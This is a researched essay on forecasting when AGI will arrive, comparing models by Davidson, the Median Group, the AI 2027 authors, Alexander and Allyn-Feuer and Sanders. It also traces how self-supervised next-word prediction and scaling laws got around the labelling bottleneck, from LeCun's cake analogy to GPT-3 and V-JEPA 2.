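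One hard problem can matter more than several ordinary ones. If researchers work on three problems in parallel and one takes 70 years on average instead of 7, the chance of solving all three in 20 years falls from 84% to 22%. Adding seven more 7-year problems to the original three would lower the chance only from 84% to 55%. This is why unsupervised learning was such an important exception to Karnofsky's argument.

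Karnofsky needed only a 10% chance within 20 years. A single remaining problem would give that chance even if it took 190 years on average, as would three problems solved one after another if each took about 18 years on average. Mitchell's list gives a half-life of 21 years, or an average of about 30 years per problem. At that rate, the chance of solving three problems within 20 years is 3% if they must be solved one after another and 11% if researchers can work on them at the same time. His conclusion can therefore hold even if progress on one problem is quite slow, but it is much less likely to hold if he needs three breakthroughs in a fixed order.

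The table also assumes that the forecaster knows the average is 7 years. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to be 3.5 or 14 years, and that the true figure applies to every problem. For three problems in a queue, the chance hardly changes. For five, it rises from 16% to about 35%, and for ten, from under 0.1% to about 3%. Someone who is unsure how hard AI research is should therefore not be nearly certain that a long list will take a long time. The list can also shrink because one method can solve several problems, although the effective number of abilities in benchmark scores is a poor guide to how many methods remain.

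Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts describes a published model of whole brain emulation (simulating an entire human brain on a computer) that uses the side-by-side calculation. The model gives separate dates for sufficient hardware, sufficient funding, good enough brain scans and enough knowledge of neuroscience, and emulation becomes possible on the latest of the four. It gives a 25% chance that this happens by 2050 and an 88% chance by 2100. It treats the four dates as independent, though better scans would presumably help neuroscience.

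### Extending the record of past insights

In 2018 a research group called the Median Group published a model based on past breakthroughs. It assumes that AI advances through insights, which are fundamental improvements in understanding that let machines do more with the same resources. If Amodei is right that existing methods mainly need more computation and data, this assumption is wrong.

The group listed past insights that it considered at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1990s neural network design that made it easier to learn from sequences such as speech. According to Epoch AI, it then fitted a straight line to the number of insights since 1945, chose a range of probabilities for the share of necessary insights already found, and extended the line to the point where researchers would have found all of them.

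The arithmetic is simple for any particular share. If researchers have found a share s at a steady rate over T years, the remaining time is

T × (1 − s) / s.

From 1945 to 2018 is 73 years. If researchers had found half the insights by then, they would need another 73 years. If they had found 80%, they would need about 18 years, and if they had found 10%, they would need 657.

In this formula, the date does not depend on the number of insights on the list. Dividing each insight into ten smaller ones would give the same date, as long as past and future insights were divided equally finely. This removes one of the main difficulties with counting open problems, but estimating what share of the insights is left is equally difficult.

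Users could enter their own beliefs about that share or use a Pareto distribution, which leaves a substantial chance that AI needs many times more insights than researchers have found. Epoch AI reports that the model's output was a 4% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median date after the year 3000. That median mostly reflects the Pareto distribution's long tail, since no historical record could show that AI needs another thousand years of insights.

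The assumption that progress follows a straight line is also doubtful. Progress would be slower if researchers had already found the easier insights, and faster if the field kept attracting more people. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five models of AI timelines by how much they trusted each, they gave this one 3% of the total weight and Cotra's forecast based on computation 50%.

### A forecast that ignores the list

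Nobody can measure the share of the work already done, so Tom Davidson tried to forecast AGI without that figure in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. He imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that is usually considered the start of AI research. Each year, this person learned only how much labour and computation had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI being built by 2036. He defined AGI as a program, or set of programs, that could do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

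He started with Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for events whose probability is unknown. Treat each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success, and assume at the start that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failed years, it is 1/66. The chance of another 16 failures is

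65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%,

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

The rule gives absurd predictions for the early years. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that, under the rule, the people at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. Davidson therefore replaced the initial 50% with a much smaller chance, 1/X, which makes the chance after n failures 1/(X + n). With his central value of X = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 4%.

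He chose X by looking at other ambitious technologies that scientists were trying to build, inventions that had transformed work, and mathematical conjectures. He considered values between 100 and 1,000 reasonable, but admitted that his choice was highly subjective. The choice of X also affects the result more than anything else. If someone thought at the start that AGI would probably take centuries, sixty years of failure hardly change their forecast, so a very low forecast must come mainly from that initial belief.

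Davidson then tried defining an attempt as something other than a calendar year. If each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers counts as one attempt, the central estimate rises to 8%. If each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system counts as one, it rises to about 15%. He expected unusually many of these attempts by 2036 because labour and computation were growing so quickly. He averaged the approaches, allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

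This is close to Karnofsky's "at least 10%" and doesn't depend on any list of open problems. It gives his figure some independent support, but not much, because Davidson worked for the same funder and Karnofsky commented on the report.

Davidson also tried treating AGI as several separate achievements, each with its own small initial chance. Lengthening the list raised the chance of AGI by 2036. With his central starting point, the chance was 4.2% for one achievement, 5.4% for two and 6.9% for a hundred. He had kept the chance of AGI within the first hundred years of research fixed, so a longer list only moved probability from the early decades, when nobody could have finished it, to later ones. He also assumed only that at least one achievement was still missing in 2020. Requiring researchers to complete the achievements in order made little further difference.

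Given this result, a forecaster who already thinks AGI is hard because it has many parts should not lower the estimate again for that reason. A count of the remaining problems does lower the forecast, but Davidson deliberately avoided estimating that number. He also treated the difficulty of each achievement as unrelated to that of the others, an assumption he called fairly unrealistic.

Davidson's model shows how little can be concluded from past failure alone. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* was therefore too harsh in calling the approach useless, though the reader also objected that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" at building AGI. But the information the model excludes is now much better than the information it uses. Davidson recommended other methods where people can measure how far they have come and how fast they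 are moving. He also calculated that if nobody had built AGI by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. The model is at best a starting point, because its estimate falls even during years of rapid progress.

### Adding up the gaps behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the forecasts behind the scenario's date for a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can do, but 30 times faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers.

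One of their two methods resembles a queue of open problems. They first forecast when AI would score 1.5 on the research tasks in RE-Bench, which they considered about as good as the best person could do in eight hours. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and defined a series of milestones, each adding one requirement to all those before it. They estimated how many months each gap between milestones would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress.

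FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates. The table gives the median for each gap, in months.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from vague instructions, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Managing several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
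| Specialising in the work of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The median for the total time is longer than these sums, because each gap could take a little less time than expected or much more. For example, Lifland gave an 80% chance that learning to work from vague instructions would take between 0.8 and 45 months. His distribution has a median of 6 months but an average of about 21.

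A computer program repeatedly drew a random length for each gap and added up the lengths. It correlated the lengths, so that if one gap took unusually long, the others tended to as well. This makes very early and very late dates more likely without changing the average total. The program then shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up research. The resulting medians were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch endorsed the method but gave a later median of November 2033 after considering factors outside the model.

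The speed-up matters a great deal when problems must be solved one after another. In the illustrative example, five problems take 35 years on average. If solving the first makes the other four go five times faster, the average falls to 7 + 4 × 1.4 = 12.6 years. The order of the problems then matters as much as their number, because automating research saves the most time if it happens early.

This was also where the forecast went wrong. In May 2025, Lifland revised the model, mainly to better account for diminishing returns to research, and his median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a programming error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up progress before it became a superhuman coder. In one example, the program multiplied the speed of progress by 3.06 instead of 1.87. The error had changed the model's median by about nine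 months.

A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected more generally that people are bad at judging which abilities a task requires, so they discover new gaps after closing the original ones. This is Newman's argument applied to coding. The reply was that people had indeed once made this mistake about chess, but that earlier benchmarks had more obviously fallen far short of the goal. The row for "anything else" is meant to cover unknown gaps, but the time assigned to it is a guess. Lifland gave it 5.5 months and FutureSearch nearly 15.

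The group behind the scenario has since stopped adding up gaps. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with METR's time horizon, uses a guess for the horizon that would be enough for AI to replace a company's entire coding staff, and calculates when AI will reach it. The model allows for slower growth in computation and staff, AI's help with research, and the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier than the last. With typical settings, it gives December 2031 for a superhuman coder, compared with January 2027 for the simpler of the two older methods, which also extended METR's trend.

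About two of those five years come from assuming that AI helps less with research before it can do all the coding. Another comes from slower growth in computation and staff, another from counting the computation that experiments need, and the last from new estimates for other parts of the model. None comes from a longer list of missing abilities. Lifland's version of the model gave a median of late 2030 for a less demanding milestone, replacing a company's coding staff. He moved his personal estimate for it to mid-2032, with a 10% chance of a date after 2085.

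Open problems still affect the group's judgment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, considers continual learning and data efficiency the most plausible limits of current methods. He would not be very surprised if researchers had come only a small fraction of the way to human level in either, but he also thinks human level in both could be a few years away. He doubts that automating AI research requires solving these problems, since companies could retrain models often and let them keep large collections of notes. If he is right, AI could help solve them after research is automated, but if he is wrong, the forecast leaves out a step that might take decades.

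### Waiting for the next breakthrough

Critics of large language models often argue that AGI needs a new paradigm and conclude that it must be far away. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepts the premise for the sake of argument but disputes the conclusion. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has.

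To derive a formula, suppose that the present is a random moment in the wait between two breakthroughs. If a years have passed, then more than t years remain only if the present falls in the first a/(a + t) of the wait. The chance of that is simply

a / (a + t).

The transformer appeared in 2017, so a is nine years. Setting the formula to 1/2 gives a median of nine more years. Setting it to 3/4 gives t = a/3, or a 25% chance of a comparable breakthrough within three years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median is sixteen more years, with a 25% chance within about five. He points out that people who think language models will be enough for AGI expect it to arrive at about these early dates.

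The formula also gives a 10% chance that the next breakthrough will take more than 81 years, and its average wait is infinite. If breakthroughs came at a known constant rate with the same median wait of nine years, there would be a 10% chance of waiting more than 30 years. Lindy's law is therefore as much a reason to take a very late breakthrough seriously as an early one.

The result also depends on which breakthrough we count from. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the chain of thought behind reasoning models, which he dates to 2024. Anyone who considers it as important as the transformer would get a median wait of two more years. Counting from the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network that he dates to 1967, gives a median of 59 years. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, Lindy's law would have given a median date of 1985 for the next landmark on his list,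 but it came in 2010. The formula gave a 21% chance of waiting at least that long, so the delay doesn't refute it, but a single wait is very little evidence on which to base a date.

Davidson had already warned against this kind of reasoning. Someone who says that a month-old building will probably stand for another month is ignoring that most buildings last much longer. Lindy's law has a similar flaw to Laplace's rule, because it assumes that the wait could easily have ended almost at once. If a researcher in 2017 would have given a successor to the transformer a 10% chance per year, Davidson's version of the rule would now give a median of 18 more years and a 25% chance within six years, both periods twice as long as Alexander's. The correction matters less the longer the wait has already lasted.

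Alexander would reply that research effort has grown enormously. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* made the related point that if the number of people thinking about AI timing grows exponentially, a randomly chosen one will typically live only one doubling period before AGI. Likewise, if research effort had doubled every three years since 2017, and Lindy's law applied to total effort instead of years, the median wait would be less than three years.

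However, the next idea may also be harder to find than the last. Alexander says that growing numbers of researchers usually offset this, keeping the time between advances roughly constant, and he expects AI research to go faster still. The multiplication exponent in METR's study is a counterexample, since progress on it nearly stopped even though people kept working. Alexander may be right about AI as a whole, but his expectation is a judgment about AI research and doesn't follow from Lindy's law.

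A new method would also need time to become useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, though Alexander attributes most of that delay to scaling up, and companies now have the computers they need. He also expects them to switch methods quickly if scaling stalls. If a new method took two years to develop into AGI, the 25% chance would come after five years instead of three.

More importantly, AGI may need two successive breakthroughs. Lindy's law can also be derived by assuming that breakthroughs arrive at a constant but unknown rate. The chance of at least k breakthroughs within t years is then

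(t / (a + t))^k.

The chance of two breakthroughs as large as the transformer within three years is 25% squared, or about 6%. The chance reaches 25% after nine years and 50% after about 22. If the two waits are unrelated, so that an early first breakthrough is no reason to expect an early second one, those times rise to about 12 and 28 years. Alexander's argument therefore works much better against people who think one big idea is missing than against those who think several are.

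### Multiplying ten steps

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied probabilities to reach a far lower figure. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, wrote the essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. They defined AGI as AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and for their forecast to come true, companies also had to have deployed it at scale by 2043.

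They listed ten things that would have to happen, and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
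| Companies massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The biggest reduction comes from the 16% factor for the cost of running the AI. They estimated that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and expected it to improve by no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years. They were very uncertain how much computation AGI would need, and the 16% includes the possibility that it needs far less than a brain uses.

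The calculation is correct if the estimates are, but small changes to every estimate have a large combined effect. The geometric mean of the ten probabilities is about 58%, and raising it to 79% would increase the result from 0.4% to 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argue that they avoided two ways the method could mislead.

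One danger is forgetting that success at earlier steps changes the chances of later ones. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI is easy, in which case each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, and an 80% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 50% chance. Considered separately, each step has a 58% chance, and multiplying these gives 0.4%. The true chance of completing all ten is

0.2 × 0.9^10 + 0.8 × 0.5^10 ≈ 7%.

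The difference arises because anyone who has completed nine steps is almost certainly in the easy case, so the tenth step has an 89% chance of success, not 58%. To give the right figure, a forecaster has to vividly imagine having completed nine steps, and it is tempting to answer from today's point of view instead.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made some allowance for this. They assumed that a world on the way to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today and have far cheaper chips. They also thought success would make some later steps harder, because governments would be more likely to regulate AI and countries that felt threatened by it would be more likely to start a war. Correlation can therefore lower a product as well as raise it. It is hard to say whether they allowed enough for correlation, especially since they were pessimistic about AI speeding up hardware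 progress.

The other danger is treating a step as necessary when there is a way around it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's second step may be an example, because even if AGI couldn't learn a job faster than a person, a company might train one copy slowly and then duplicate it. If there were a 50% chance that this made the step unnecessary, the step's probability would rise from 40% to 70%, and the final result from 0.4% to 0.7%. That is still very small, but several alternative routes together might raise it substantially. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they kept their steps generic to allow for different routes, except that they firmly assume AGI will run on conventional semiconductor chips.

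Their demanding definition also explains part of the gap between their estimate and Karnofsky's. Under his, an AI that made revolutionary scientific discoveries could qualify without cheap robots or a huge expansion of chip production. Their first two steps, which concern the research problems, have a combined probability of 24%. Including the step on the cost of running the AI lowers this to about 4%, and the remaining seven steps lower it to 0.4%.

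## Unsupervised learning, the problem that might have stopped progress

In 2016, Karnofsky warned that the problem of unsupervised learning might slow the whole field. His warning is a fair test of such worries because nobody knew then how the research would turn out. Within about four years, researchers had a method that worked very well for text, but it needs far more data than a person does, and nothing has worked nearly as well for video.

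### Why labels looked like a bottleneck

The successful AI systems of 2016 mostly learned either from examples that people had labelled, as image classifiers and speech recognisers did, or by trying to raise a score, as game-playing programs did. A computer can easily keep score in Go, but few activities outside games have a score. LeCun points out in *How Could Machines Learn as Efficiently as Animals and Humans?* that even where a score exists, the usual methods need too many trials to be practical in the real world.

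Labels are also expensive, because each new task usually needs its own set. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that a task usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. To build a program that criticises short stories, for example, someone would first have had to collect thousands of stories with criticisms attached.

Labels also contain little information for a large network to learn from. In *Deep Learning*, a critique from the end of 2017, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives the example of the network behind the 2012 ImageNet result, which had 60 million parameters and learned from about a million photographs in about a thousand categories. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking one category out of a thousand takes about ten bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10). A million labels therefore provide about 10 million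 bits, or one bit for every six parameters.

*A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017) quotes a similar argument about people from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. The brain has about 10^14 connections between nerve cells, but a life lasts only about 10^9 seconds, which leaves about 100,000 connections to set per second. No teacher can give 100,000 corrections a second, so Hinton concluded that people must learn mostly from what they see, hear and feel.

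These calculations explain why many researchers expected labels to become a limit as networks grew. They don't prove that machines need unsupervised learning, since the ImageNet network generalised well despite having more parameters than there were bits in its training labels.

### LeCun's cake

In March 2016, after AlphaGo had taken a winning lead over Lee Sedol, a post on the technology site Slashdot claimed that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied that this was "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong", according to Information Age's *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief*. He compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself, supervised learning (learning from labels) as the icing, and reinforcement learning as the cherry. He said researchers could make the icing and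 the cherry, but not the cake. He also asked about the obstacles that nobody knew of yet.

In his 2017 slides, LeCun based the proportions on how much information a machine has to predict in each trial.

| Kind of learning | Part of the cake | What the machine predicts | Information per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | cherry | an occasional reward | a few bits |
| Supervised | icing | a category or a few numbers that people supply | 10 to 10,000 bits |
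| Unsupervised | cake | any part of the input from any other part | millions of bits |

He warned that the millions of bits were "unreliable". The next frame of a video contains a great deal of information, but much of it is detail such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

### What the methods of 2016 lacked

Researchers already had several ways to learn without labels. One was the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from that list. For a photograph, the list might record the colours of large areas but not whether the animal is a cat or a dog. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) explain in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* that reconstruction is only a stand-in for the tasks people care about, so a network can get better at it without learning anything useful for those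 tasks.

A generative adversarial network consists of two networks. One generates pictures, and the other tries to tell them apart from real ones, which pushes the first to make more realistic pictures. LeCun called this approach "extremely promising" and used it to predict up to 50 frames of video. The results were sharper than those of older methods, but he said his group was still "far from a complete solution".

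For text, the most successful method was word vectors. Google's Word2vec, from 2013, gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that often appear near it, so "doctor" and "nurse" get similar lists. These lists helped many language programs, but "bank" gets the same list whether the sentence is about rivers or money. Other researchers tried to represent whole sentences by training a network to predict the sentences before and after a given sentence in a novel. According to Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, programs trained directly on labels for a task still did better, often with only a few thousand labelled examples.

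They also mention a 2015 paper in which Andrew Dai and Quoc Le trained a network on unlabelled text and then adjusted it with labelled examples. In one version, the network trained on the unlabelled text by predicting what came next. The network set records on several tests of sorting texts into categories. So the method that later worked so well was already in print when Karnofsky wrote, but few people recognised its importance.

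### How predicting the next word works

The text itself provides the right answers when a model learns to predict the next word, so nobody has to label anything. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. It works as follows:

1. A program splits a large collection of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. The model takes the tokens up to some point and calculates a probability for every possible next token.
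3. The program looks up which token actually came next.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more probable in the same context.
5. It repeats this for billions of tokens.

The loss measures how badly the model predicted a text. It is the negative sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next:

L = −Σ log p(word | preceding words)

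A word adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and a lot if the model gave it a very low probability. Suppose each word in "Rome is in Italy" is one token, the loss uses natural logarithms, and a model gives the words the following probabilities.

| Word | Probability given the preceding words | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| is | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| in | 0.1 | 2.30 |
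| Italy | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Total | | 10.93 |

The average loss is 2.73 per word. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, about 15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely words.

Suppose a second model has learned only that a country comes next, and divides the probability evenly among 50 countries. It gives "Italy" a probability of 0.02, so that word adds 3.91 to the loss instead of 0.11, and the total rises to 14.73. Training to lower the loss therefore pushes the second model to learn where Rome is, although nobody has asked it about geography.

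Learning grammar also lowers a model's loss. After "the keys to the cabinet", the loss is lower if the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", which means keeping track of "keys" and ignoring the nearer word "cabinet". Predicting some words takes a little inference. LeCun's slides use a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase to illustrate the common sense that machines lacked. If the text continues "so the owner borrowed a bigger", then "suitcase" should be much more probable than "trophy", because a bigger trophy wouldn't help.

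A low loss doesn't guarantee that a model has learned such things properly, because the model can often do well just by learning which words tend to appear together. Inference also has little effect on the average loss. If one token in a thousand requires inference, and getting that token right lowers its loss by 3.8, the average falls by only about 0.004. A model probably learns most of these rarer skills only after it has learned the common patterns, which is one reason so much data and computation turned out to be necessary.

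### From a sentiment neuron to GPT-3

In April 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI published an early result showing what this kind of prediction could do. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, which is usually a single letter. Training took about a month on four graphics chips. They then left the network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its internal numbers to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

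The classifier was right 91.8% of the time. The previous record, set by a combination of 30 models, was 90.2%, and the classifier needed only a few hundred labelled examples to beat it. One of the network's 4,096 units had learned to track sentiment, because this helped the network predict letters. On another set of film reviews, that unit alone was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 92.9% for all the units together. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network generated favourable or unfavourable reviews.

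The method still had clear limits. The network did badly at judging how similar two descriptions of pictures were. On reviews of businesses, using ten thousand times as many labels raised accuracy by only a little over 1%. The researchers suspected that a network trained only on product reviews knew too little about other subjects.

OpenAI's first GPT model, from June 2018, used the newer transformer design and learned from more than 7,000 unpublished books. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, reports a perplexity of 18.4 per token on the books. The researchers then trained the model further on labelled examples for each task. It set records on 9 of 12 sets of language tasks, and it chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, up from the previous best of 77.6%. The researchers still considered it unclear which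 training goal worked best for learning from unlabelled text.

Google's *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) followed in October. The researchers selected 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. The training text was 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. In 2018, the best score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, rose from 68.9 before GPT to 72.8 with GPT and 80.5 with BERT.

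GPT and BERT still needed labelled examples for each new task, but GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, mostly did not. It had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, according to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). A user could describe a task in words and add a few examples, and the model would continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. Brown and his co-authors found that it correctly answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last figure beat the best specially trained systems that also answered without looking anything up.

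*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that this ability was mostly absent from GPT-2, which was over 100 times smaller. On a test of answering questions during a conversation, GPT-2 scored 55 with no examples and GPT-3 scored 81.5.

One of Marcus's objections from 2017 is a useful test of this progress. He wrote that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning an abstract idea from a verbal definition. His example was the made-up word "schmister", meaning a sister over 10 but under 21. After hearing this definition once, a person can say whether they have any schmisters. By 2020, GPT-3 could use a made-up word in a sentence after a single definition. This is easier than working out who counts as a schmister, but it shows that deep learning had at least part of the mechanism Marcus said was missing.

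### What the scaling laws predicted

Four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported how the loss falls as models grow. They trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that the loss followed simple formulas called power laws. When the number of parameters, N, is the only limit, the loss per token is about

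L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076.

Similar formulas apply when data or computation is the limit. The exponents are small, so each improvement requires a large increase in resources.

| What limits the model | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 6% | about 1,500 times |
| Computation, used as efficiently as possible | 0.050 | 3% | about a million times |

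With plenty of data, the formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters and 1.60 for one with GPT-3's 175 billion. Having more than a hundred times as many parameters cuts the perplexity from 10 to 5, so the larger model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among five equally likely tokens instead of ten. Small reductions in loss can reflect many new skills, as the Rome and suitcase examples suggest.

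Kaplan and his co-authors saw no sign that the trends were ending, but noted that they must level off before the loss reaches zero. Nobody can be sure what comes after "her favourite colour is", however much they have read. Researchers therefore now usually write the law as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) does,

L = L∞ + A · C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation, data or parameters, A and α are constants, and L∞ is a floor that no increase in C can remove. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) describes the usual interpretation of the floor as the unpredictability of natural text itself.

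With these laws, a company could estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it, so the timing of progress became predictable by at least one measure. But the laws don't show which abilities a lower loss will bring. Brown and his co-authors thought it plausible that learning from examples in the prompt would improve with size, and built GPT-3 partly to test this. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that workshop participants still found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data.

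### Why video is harder than text

LeCun expected much of the progress to come from video. The main technical difficulty, according to the abstract of *Predictive Learning*, his December 2016 talk at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, was that the world is only partially predictable. The language models that Kaplan and his co-authors studied handled uncertainty by assigning a probability to each of about 50,000 possible tokens.

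A tiny greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256^4096 possible forms, a number with nearly 10,000 digits. Many early systems therefore predicted a single image and measured the squared difference between each predicted pixel and the real one.

This produces blurry results. Suppose a white ball on a black background is equally likely to roll left or right. A pixel on the left will be white (1) or black (0), each with a 50% chance. If the system predicts a shade x, its expected error is

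0.5 × (1 − x)² + 0.5 × x²,

which is lowest when x = 0.5. The best prediction under this measure is therefore a grey ball on each side, a picture that will never occur.

Modern video generators avoid the blur by producing one plausible future instead of an average, and their clips are often sharp and convincing. But they have to generate every ripple and leaf as well as the things that matter, which takes a lot of computation.

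LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts embeddings, which are lists of numbers, instead of pixels. One encoder network turns the visible part of a video into an embedding, and a second does the same for the hidden part. A third network, the predictor, predicts the second embedding from the first, and the loss is the distance between the predicted and actual embeddings. If the leaves are unpredictable, the encoders can learn to omit them and keep the ball's position and movement.

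The encoders could leave out everything by producing the same list for every video, which would make the prediction always perfect but useless. Designers need extra measures to prevent this, such as making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first. Next-word prediction doesn't have this problem, because the model can't change the words it has to predict.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025), from LeCun's then employer Meta, is the most prominent test of the idea. The model learned from over a million hours of internet video. *World Models* (2026), a June survey, gives its main results. On a test of recognising movements, it was right 77.3% of the time. On a test of predicting what a person in a kitchen would do next, its five best guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could plan the movements of robot arms in places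 it had never seen, without training on the specific tasks.

These results are impressive for so little robot data, but they are a long way from a GPT-3 for video. The developers still used labeled data to train the classifiers that produced the recognition scores. The robots' tasks were picking up and moving objects, and people supplied intermediate goals for the harder ones. The AI Index still listed learning from video as a weakness in 2026.

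### Learning from as little as a child

Next-word prediction also needs far more language than a person does. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) cites an estimate that an average young American child hears about 6 million words a year. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words at about three quarters of a word per token. At that rate, a child would need about 37,500 years to hear as many words.

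Brown and his co-authors acknowledged this weakness. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, but only after reading much more text than anyone could in a lifetime. They were also unsure how often it learned a new task from the examples and how often it recognised one from its training. They thought it probably learned to unscramble words from the examples, but must have learned to translate from its training text.

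The comparison is less extreme for video. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 17,500 hours of visual experience by the age of four, and V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 50 times as much. But the child understands far more about the physical world than the model does, and has also learned by handling things.

Marcus thought children's learning was different in kind. He described his daughter climbing through the gap between the seat and back of a chair, a task she set herself and had to solve step by step. He argued that systems trained to predict the next frame of a video would still need a lot of data and be unable to reason in an open-ended way. His criticism still partly holds for data, but looks much weaker for reasoning, at least in text.

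### Was the problem solved?

Researchers solved unsupervised learning for text in the sense that AI can now improve without needing more and more labels. They have not solved the problem of learning as a child does, by watching the world and with modest amounts of data, but got around it by using a huge supply of text.

That text is unlabelled only in a narrow sense. The web contains translations next to the originals, questions followed by answers, and reviews next to star ratings. Billions of people have described the world in words and picked out what matters. A video of a kitchen contains more raw information than a recipe, but nobody has marked which parts are important. Language models therefore learn from records of human thought, which is probably easier than learning from observation alone.

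Still, this worked better than LeCun's argument suggested. He claimed in his slides that machines had to learn how the world works by observation to acquire common sense. Language models acquired a good deal of common sense by reading, and now easily handle sentences like the one about the trophy.

Prediction was also not enough on its own. Brown and his co-authors expected that scaling it would eventually "hit limits", and suggested adding human judgments, reinforcement learning and images. Companies have since added all three. LeCun's cake was a good description of how companies built the language models of the early 2020s, which learned mostly from unlabelled text, then from human examples, and then from rewards. Reinforcement learning, the cherry on his cake, has since taken on a much larger role because reasoning models depend heavily on it. DeepMind's researchers had answered LeCun's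 original slide with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019).

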